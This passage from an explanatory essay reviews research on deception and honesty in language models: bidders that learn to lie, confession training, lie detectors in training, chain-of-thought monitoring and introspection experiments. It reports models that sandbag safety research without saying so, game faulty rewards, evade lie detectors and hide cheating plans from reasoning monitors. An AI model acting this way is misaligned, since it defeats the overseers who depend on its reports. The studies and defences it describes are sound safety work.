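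GPT-4o played the client. It received the bidders' statements but not their true prices and abilities, and it had to choose a winner partly by whether each bidder promised to meet the client's requirements. GPT-4o also served as an auditor, which received the true information and counted false claims. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and usually agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive.

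After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won, considered why, and rewrote its own written instructions. It did this only once, and its parameters stayed the same, so this was not training in the usual sense. The request to revise did not mention honesty or deception. These are the results for bidders whose original instructions didn't mention deception either:

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
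|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that a rare alternative could not spread against it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each bidder changed its instructions only once. A test would let a few honest bidders compete among deceptive ones over many rounds to see whether honesty spread. Deception also didn't emerge during the experiment, because the bidders had already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised their instructions.

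The rise in contracts won is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those from a version in which each bidder made a single pitch and neither won more than 12% of the time, even though the client had to name one of them. When bidders debated over several turns, their shares of the wins added up to 100%. If the "after" figures come from debates, the change of format could explain much of the improvement. The measures of deception are inconsistent too. If a bidder speaks only once per session, the share of turns with false claims must equal the share of sessions with them, but the figures for Qwen3-Max are 52% of turns and 88% of sessions.

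In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues also told some bidders not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. The bidders' basic instructions still allowed lying, and nobody could catch them. Gemini won every contract with this guidance, but this is little evidence of how honest bidders would do, because Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. They concentrated these claims in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts deceptive claims.

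Strategies developed in one scenario were then tested in nine others. With guidance to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won every contract. With guidance to be honest, Qwen won 67%, while bidders with unrevised strategies won 11% to 22%. Deception transfers easily because a bidder can falsely claim to meet any requirement, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real advantage in each case.

Bidders also judged whether they had been deceptive. After neutral or honesty-guided revision, they acknowledged all the deception the auditor found. After guidance to deceive, Gemini acknowledged 67% and Qwen 70%, and some bidders called their claims bluffing or normal tactics. Ying and colleagues describe this as self-deception, but the denials don't show what the bidders believed. A bidder told to win at all costs might deny a lie that it still represents as false.

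### What a simulated contest can show

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. These percentages are relative increases, so a large one can mean only a few extra falsehoods.

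Simulations like these can show that a model will find and use deception when it is rewarded, but not how often it is rewarded outside the simulation, because the researchers decide what the audience can check. Ying's client never finds out whether the winner keeps its promises, so lying carries no penalty. If clients could penalise the lies they discovered, lying would help only if clients missed enough of the lies, as with the punished deceivers in the Price equation example. A false promise to finish in 14 days would then probably hurt the liar, since every client notices when the work is a week late, but a false claim about the quality of hidden code might still help.

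### When capability and deception both raise fitness

In Harris's model of self-designing AI systems, real ability need not crowd out deception, even after many generations of competition. Bounded fitness and locked copies push average fitness in the model towards the highest reachable value. To show that deception can persist, Harris treats fitness as the sum of a contribution from capability and a contribution from deceiving human evaluators.

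Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 to fitness and deception up to 2. A program can combine any reachable level of one with any reachable level of the other, so the highest total is 10. If deception contributed only 1.5 on average, average fitness could not exceed 9.5. Average fitness can therefore approach 10 only if both contributions approach their maximums. Greater capability doesn't displace deception, because a system with both leaves more descendants than one with capability alone.

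The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are inherited independently. If they competed for the same computing power, the fittest program might use all of it on capability. For example, if a program has ten units to divide, each worth 1 if used for capability or 0.5 if used for deception, it does best with no deception. The theorem depends just as heavily on the assumption that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught and rejected enough deceivers, deception would reduce fitness, and the same proof would predict as little deception as possible. The theorem describes where the population ends up but not how long it takes to get there.

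Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. If no person's opinion affects the outcome, fooling people brings no advantage. He acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Objective right-or-wrong grading isn't enough to make models honest. Models can't flatter an answer key, but they can gain points by guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test. One abstains on the rest and scores 60, while the other guesses, gets a quarter of them right and scores 70. If developers start with equal numbers of each and copy them in proportion to their scores, the guesser's share grows to 54% in one generation and 82% in ten. The guesser spreads without deceiving any evaluator, but its confident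 guesses will mislead users. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score 40 and the abstainer would spread instead.

Judging answers by objective criteria removes the advantage of deceiving a judge, but the scoring rule must also reward honesty about uncertainty. This combination works for questions with known answers. For advice, explanations and long reports, developers must either rely on someone's judgement or find a separate way to reward honesty.

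### Selection by imperfect tests

Developers also test whether models behave well, and choose among them partly by the results. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated how such tests might shape a population of models over time. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief affects the model's test score and, separately, the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, so the simulation concerns misleading test results rather than dishonest statements.

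The most important quantity is the correlation ρ between a belief's effect on the score and its effect on the world. If Eicher draws beliefs at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive ones is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share of beliefs that are deceptive, meaning they raise the test score but do harm, is 25% when the test is unrelated to real value, 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and zero at a perfect correlation. Selection increases this share because it removes beliefs that lower the score, whether or not they do good. Among beliefs that raise the score, the deceptive share is twice as high, at 50% for an unrelated test and 20% at a correlation of 0.8. In the simulation with an unrelated test, the deceptive share rose from 25% to about 35%.

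Eicher reports a more alarming rise in a version with separate groups of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, but overstates it by comparing the deceptive group's starting share of 10% with a final share of 32% for all deceptive beliefs. Some beliefs in the neutral group also raise the score and do harm, so the share of deceptive beliefs was above 10% from the start.

The simulation also compared ways of improving the tests. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and slightly reduced the models' real value. Gradually improving the correlation between score and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell. Eicher treats the lower scores as an economic loss, though they could equally mean that the test no longer rewarded harmful beliefs.

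The best result came from combining better measurement, new questions and mutation, which lets models acquire beliefs that their parents lacked. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, real value rose and scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell from the simulation whether all three were necessary. Mutation probably helped because selection alone can only choose among beliefs already in the population, however good the test is.

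## Training that rewards honest reports and readable reasoning

When no answer key exists, developers can ask the model where its answer falls short. But if a single score covers both the answer and the admission, a model that admits a fault risks a lower reward than one that hides it. Developers can try to reward the admission separately, check answers with a lie detector, or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

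### A separate reward for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model (a network that scores text) grades the confession only for honesty. This grade never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

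Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, imagine a programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of cheating on successfully. If a single grader read the answer and the report together, and gave a point only when it believed the problem was solved, the model would do best to cheat and deny it. Suppose instead that the report has its own grader, which believes a false denial 50% of the time and accepts a true report 90% of the time. The average rewards are then:

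| What the model does | Answer | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A model now earns more reward for admitting to cheating than for denying it, but cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

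The argument depends on true admissions being easier to confirm than false denials are to pass off, which Barak and colleagues think is usually the case. A model that cheated can point to the line of code that did it, so the grader has only one claim to check. To expose a false denial, the grader would have to search the whole answer for faults. If they are right, confessions are the kind of honest signal that trade-off theory allows, one that an honest sender loses nothing by sending and a liar gains nothing by faking.

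A flawed grader can reward dishonesty. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could when helping with AI safety research, without saying so. It completed 10% of the scored items in tasks described as safety research, and 16% in technically identical tasks described as research on AI capabilities. In some tests, one of the graders used in training rated this silent withholding above both an open refusal and full help. OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the behaviour.

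### What the confessions revealed

OpenAI tested its trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and other misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The definition suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about one in 18 if the model broke them in 80% of the tests, and more than one in five if it broke them in only 20%.

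A more telling experiment deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to label them with the required word counts even when those counts were wrong. The grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This fits the claim that telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. But a biased summary of a long report may be harder to check than a miscounted sentence, even after someone points it out.

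Almost all the failures to confess occurred because the model was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. Such a model is honest but lacks self-knowledge, like Hendrycks's imagined system that sincerely believes a dangerous plan is safe. Confession training may not help much with this, because the grader has no answer key either. The grader rewards the report that the evidence best supports, so a mistaken report scores well if neither the model nor the grader detects the error.

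Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction when it had misbehaved, where before it had often said it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training.

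Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, in which the model could learn that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. A grader can check whether an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it. People's explanations of their own choices are similarly hard to check.

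The separation also protects an honest model only during training. If a company later chose among versions of a model by how many faults they confessed, it would favour those that confessed less, even if they behaved no better.

### Putting a lie detector into training

A lie detector that reads the activity inside a network might reveal lies that people miss, but a model could learn to evade the detector without becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

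Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened to an app that recently recommended unsuitable content to minors. The truthful answer describes the incident and the other denies it. They trained a simple detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated raters gave a truthful answer 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

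By the rule from the Price equation example, lying should score worse on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies, because an undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth and a detected lie scores 2 points less. A lie chosen at random would average −0.1 points against a detector that catches 70% of lies, compared with 1 point for the truth. Yet when Cundy and Gleave trained models by reinforcement learning with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, the models went on to lie in more than 85% of their answers.

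The rule fails here because it holds only if every lie has the same chance of being caught. Reinforcement learning rewards the lies that a detector misses, so those lies become more common and the detector's success rate falls as training proceeds. The cheat in the earlier example about choosing partners gained in the same way when he improved his act.

The training method made a large difference. In the reinforcement learning that Cundy and Gleave used, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from fixed pairs of answers written beforehand, so it has much less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. Three of their trained models show the contrast:

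| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

With fixed pairs, lying increased gradually as detectors got worse, but it stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

It also mattered how far the model could drift from its starting point, which was a fairly honest assistant. Developers often limit drift by maximising

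reward − β × D

where D measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero, while with a small one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. Just as teaching could preserve honesty in the Price equation example although deception paid, an honest starting point can preserve it here if training stays close enough.

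A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Increasing the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% also increased the false alarm rate on truthful answers from 0.1% to 1%. For a million truthful answers, that means 10,000 needless checks by an expensive reviewer instead of 1,000. A developer who wants to save money will therefore be tempted to use the less sensitive setting, which teaches the model to lie.

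The good results may be fragile. Cundy and Gleave suspect that strong detectors worked partly because so few lies got through that the reward model never learned to reward them. With a more accurate reward model, the trained models generally lied more. The experiments used one dataset and models with at most eight billion parameters, and developers of the most advanced reasoning models tend to use a small β. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, fixed pairs, a strong penalty for drift, and a separate monitor, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

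### Why written reasoning can be informative

Developers can also learn from text that nobody rewarded for honesty. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the simplest kind of training rewards only the answer. Training keeps the chain of thought because it leads to better answers, so by the definition used so far it is not a signal to overseers, just as breath is not a signal to mosquitoes.

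A model's written reasoning can still reveal cheating, because hard problems need written intermediate steps. A network does only a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can write down a result and use it later. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them to get 4,042. Anyone can read these notes, and they can also read a plan to cheat if the plan is too complicated for the model to carry out without writing it down.

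OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can expose misbehaviour far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. OpenAI researchers also found, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, that longer reasoning tends to be more revealing. GPT-6 Astra's withheld effort is another example. According to IT之家, the gap between safety and capability tasks was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed the cases in which the model had refused or written that it would secretly withhold help. When OpenAI also removed every case in which the reasoning contained even a passing ethical worry, the gap shrank to 0.75 points, so the reasoning contained a clue to the withheld effort that users never received.

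A model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can answer without it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, a 2026 article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model that already has the answer from a hint doesn't need to write down where it came from. But leaving out a hint is not always concealment, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026.

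Even reasoning that a model needs for its task may omit what an overseer wants to know. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose a model writes programs in two styles, each half the time, and half the programs in each style cheat. If the model's reasoning discusses only the style, it reveals a lot about the program but nothing about whether the program cheats.

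Anwar and colleagues also show that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning gives about some property of the answer, such as whether it cheats, beyond what the prompt gives. If I is 0.02, for example, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

A monitor can miss more violations when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. It missed 19% of violations when it read the actions alone and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It doesn't explain the result either, but plausible justifications in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor, much as fluent wrong answers persuade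 human raters.

### When rewards and readable reasoning conflict

Developers may also want to reward the reasoning itself. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026), by Max Kaufmann, David Lindner and colleagues, examines when this is safe. Its title names three ways such a reward can relate to the reward for the answer. The two are aligned if the same reasoning earns both. For example, rewarding a model for showing every step of a long sum also helps it get the sum right. They are orthogonal if earning one does not affect earning the other, as when developers reward a model for reasoning in English but it could solve the problem equally well in any language.

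Rewards for answers and for reasoning conflict when the highest-scoring answer requires reasoning that loses points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a model can either solve the problem honestly 40% of the time or cheat and always get the point. A monitor deducts 0.7 points if the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. Cheating openly then earns 0.3 points, less than the average of 0.4 for honest work. But if the model can cheat without writing the plan down, it still earns 1 point, so training teaches it to hide the plan and keep cheating. If cheating without a written plan would succeed only 30% of the time, honest work would score higher. The penalty therefore prevents cheating only where the model needs to write out its plan.

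Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried a penalty of this kind in 2025, and the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Anwar and colleagues found the same with a seven-billion-parameter model and hard maths problems. They designed the automatic grader to give full marks to certain wrong answers, and a monitor checked the reasoning for signs that the model was exploiting this flaw. The model learned to exploit it while writing reasoning that looked genuine.

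Conflict can also arise by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

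A model's reasoning won't necessarily be readable just because training leaves it alone. Some researchers had reported that reasoning becomes more informative early in training with right-or-wrong rewards, as a "free gift". Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, compared several families of models and kinds of training data and found that this doesn't always happen. The improvement depended strongly on the data, particularly on how varied they were and whether they included practice in following instructions. Models that got better at solving problems did not necessarily become more transparent. In this respect, readable reasoning is a by-product of training and can disappear when the conditions that produced it change.

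### Rewards that miss the purpose of the task

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when training rewards only the answer and the reward is faulty. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with a correct and a faulty reward. One task set a word limit, and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, models compared two equally good responses, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, models wrote programs, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed some tests but not all.

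Models trained on the faulty reward did what that reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of these cases. In the first task, models wrote up to three times the word limit, although their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In the programming task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only a little, and not at all where the reasoning lacked the relevant information.

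Yan and Hewitt conclude that models reason about their instructions rather than about what earns the reward. Removing the word limit from the instructions did not generally help, so the problem does not depend on the instructions openly contradicting the reward.

These results fit the idea that reasoning is reliably informative only when the task requires it. A model needs no planning to write too much or prefer Gemini, so it can learn to do either without mentioning it. The experiments are weaker evidence about misbehaviour that takes many steps. The programming reward was also stranger than most real errors, because it gave nothing for a correct program, whereas incomplete tests would normally reward correct programs as well as some faulty ones. The monitor could not see the answers, so the 18% figure measures what the reasoning revealed, not how often developers would miss the problem.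 Developers could have found every violation of the word limit by counting the words in each answer.

Their remedy is to work out what the reward favours and teach the model to say so. After a first round of training, another language model compares high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most improves an untrained model's score. They then repeat the training with that description added to half of the prompts, but update the model as if the description were absent, so that the model learns to write it into its reasoning unprompted.

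The monitor then caught 85% of the cases on average. The models still followed the faulty reward 79% of the time, so the method, like confessions, mainly makes misbehaviour visible. It also produced more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially when the task was to compare responses.

### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that is informative about the answer. The model attempts each problem 16 times. For each attempt, they divide the answer's probability given its own reasoning by its average probability given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The extra reward is the natural logarithm of that ratio. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, before adjustments for length and scale. If the answer is equally likely after any of the 16, the reward is zero,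 so reasoning that would suit any answer earns nothing extra.

This reward reduced exploitation of the flawed maths grader and kept the reasoning more transparent, even when the monitor was part of the training. The reward doesn't require answers to be labelled honest or dishonest. But it rewards any information about the answer, so a model could in principle earn it by discussing a program's style without mentioning the cheating. Anwar and colleagues found that monitors still usually became more accurate as this information increased.

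Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. They want the reasoning to be sufficient to predict the answer, complete enough that the prompt adds nothing, and necessary, so that changing it would change the answer. A model that takes its answer straight from a hint fails the second condition. During training, one of their methods prevents the part of the network that produces the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, which strengthens the route through the reasoning. In tests on arithmetic with hints and on repairing faulty programs, their methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and one of the measures of necessity ranked two models in the wrong order.

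Whether such methods are enough will depend on how much future models need to write down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Better pre-training and some changes in network design improved their ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase their control over it. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability but expects the reasoning of more capable models to become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

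Confessions could become more important if this continues, because OpenAI found that they worked even when a model wrote no reasoning before its answer. They are not yet a full substitute for the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead, it did worse in many of their tests, though some of these measured the influence of hints and biases rather than wrongdoing. A confession also follows a fixed form, so a model may answer every question in it honestly and still leave out a problem the questions don't cover.

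## Whether language models learn to report their own states

A grader can check a model's confession to a wrong answer against the answer itself, but has nothing comparable to check when the model reports that it is unsure, prefers quiet washing machines or has just had an odd thought. Developers would like to rely on such reports, but they first need to know whether the reported state causes the report, and they can't find that out by asking the model.

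### Why asking is not enough

A model that imitates human writing can talk about doubts, moods and motives whether or not it has any corresponding state. In 2024 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober developed this into what they call the mimicry argument. A wasp's yellow and black stripes are a good sign that it has a sting. A hoverfly has no sting, and its stripes are not a good sign of one because they evolved to look like a wasp's to birds. Schwitzgebel and Pober think a chatbot's talk about its inner life is like the hoverfly's stripes. In people such talk usually goes with an inner life, but developers train chatbots to produce text that resembles human text and pleases human readers.

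The argument shows that the resemblance is poor evidence that chatbots have inner states, not that they lack them. Suppose people say "I have a headache" half the time when they have one and 1% of the time when they don't. Hearing the sentence then multiplies the odds that they have a headache by 50. If a model produces the sentence equally often whatever its internal state, hearing it doesn't change the odds that the model is in any particular state.

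The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a related difficulty called the gaming problem. Researchers test whether animals have feelings by looking for behaviour that feelings would explain, such as tending a wound. A crab that tends its wound did not learn to do so from descriptions of what convinces people. A language model's training text contains those descriptions, and its training may reward convincing people. The model can therefore meet the behavioural criteria for feeling for reasons that have nothing to do with feeling. Adding more criteria doesn't help for long, because descriptions of them soon become training text too.

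Both arguments concern consciousness, which none of the experiments below tests. But they apply equally to more modest reports, such as a model's statement that price mattered most in its choice. Researchers can test these reports by giving the model a state that no human text describes and checking whether its reports match that state.

### Preferences learned from choices alone

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with random preferences. They gave each of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine, a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, such as price and noise. An option's value is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the feature's position in its range, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose there are only two features, and Samsa's weights are −100 for price and 60 for capacity.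 A machine at 0.2 of the price range and 0.3 of the capacity range is worth −20 + 18 = −2. A machine at 0.5 for price and 0.7 for capacity is worth −50 + 42 = −8, so he should choose the first.

The models saw pairs of options and learned to pick the one with the higher value, but they never saw the feature weights that determined it. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked them how heavily they had weighted each feature. The weights were random, so the models couldn't work out the answer from common sense about washing machines. They also couldn't look back at their choices, because the conversation was new.

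The researchers worked out which weights best explained each model's choices. They compared these with the intended weights and with the weights the model reported, using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training step | Choices and intended preferences | Self-reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
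| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

This training didn't reward accurate self-reports, so they appeared as a by-product of learning to choose, and only late in training. But the researchers did select for accuracy when they chose the training settings, because they tried 15 combinations and kept the one with the best average of the two measures at step 2,000. With their original settings, the model's self-reports only began to recover the moderate accuracy they had before training. The figure of 0.83 therefore shows that this kind of training can produce accurate self-reports, but not that it usually does.

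Smaller models in the same family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well but not to report their preferences. Before training, all but the smallest had reported their preferences somewhat accurately, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training them on random preferences broke that connection. Afterward, the reports of the models with four and eight billion parameters tended to be the opposite of their choices, and the researchers can only speculate about why. With Google's Gemma 4, too, only the larger version, with 31 billion parameters, learned to report accurately. In each Gemma run, however, the reports either improved at the same time as the choices, rather than later, or stayed poor.

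### Where the preference is stored

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, one layer at a time, and found that the model's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suspect that the model already had some way of putting its states into words, but that this mechanism could use the preferences only once training had stored them in early enough layers.

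A further experiment supports this. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers left the reports uninformative or worse, so the improvement did not come simply from changing fewer parameters.

The researchers also looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Layer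 38 contributed most to reports in both groups and to choices in accurate reporters, but layer 49 contributed most to choices in inaccurate reporters. The two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so this measure can't yet reliably identify an individual model that reports inaccurately.

The preferences also belonged to characters the model was playing. A novelist can tell you what her characters like without introspecting, and the model may have stored a fact such as "Samsa dislikes noise" and used it both to make choices and to report preferences. Its reports would then have the same source as its choices, which is more than mimicry, but they would not show that the model can observe its own thinking as it happens.

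### Injecting a concept

Researchers can test whether a model can observe its own thinking by changing its internal activity and asking whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with models made by Anthropic, where he works. He recorded a model's activity when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

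A model can name an injected concept without any self-knowledge, because injecting the pattern for bread makes it more likely to write "bread". Noticing the injection is harder, since nothing in the conversation reveals it. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best of the models tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. When the injection was weak, they usually didn't report one, and when it was strong, their answers often stopped making sense. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean was calm.

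Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make a model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would let it do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

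In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it. People in choice-blindness experiments accept a swapped photograph as the one they chose, even though nobody has altered their brain activity. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activity, although injecting the matching pattern could make it answer wrongly.

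Models also described some injected thoughts as intrusive, or claimed to have feelings about them. Lindsey's experiments can't show whether these descriptions are accurate, and a model trained on human accounts of intrusive thoughts would probably produce them even if they weren't.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. In the layers where detection worked best, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of coherent answers for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

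Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to an injected thought, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They think a model names the concept correctly mainly because the injection keeps pushing it towards that concept as it writes. This fits the timing, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected the injection almost as often. It mentioned the concept much less often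 when they had injected it at a later layer, but about as often when they had used an earlier one, so continued pushing may not explain every correct name.

On this account, the models resemble Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who felt a preference but invented its cause. With the models, though, researchers know what they injected, so they can tell which part of the report is invented.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that, at many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this did not happen, in 29% of coherent answers Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so a general tendency to say yes explains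 only part of the result.

### Which training produces detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated when this ability appears. Lindsey is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his findings, but the team used open models that others can examine. One was OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After pre-training, and still after training on written examples of good answers, the model often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. The version trained with direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers, was the first that could tell whether an injection had happened.

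The researchers then took the version trained only on written examples and trained it further in several ways. The table shows how often each version reported an injection when there was one, minus how often it did so when there wasn't:

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pairs of better and worse answers | +14.4 |
| The better answers alone | −13.5 |
| The pairs with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
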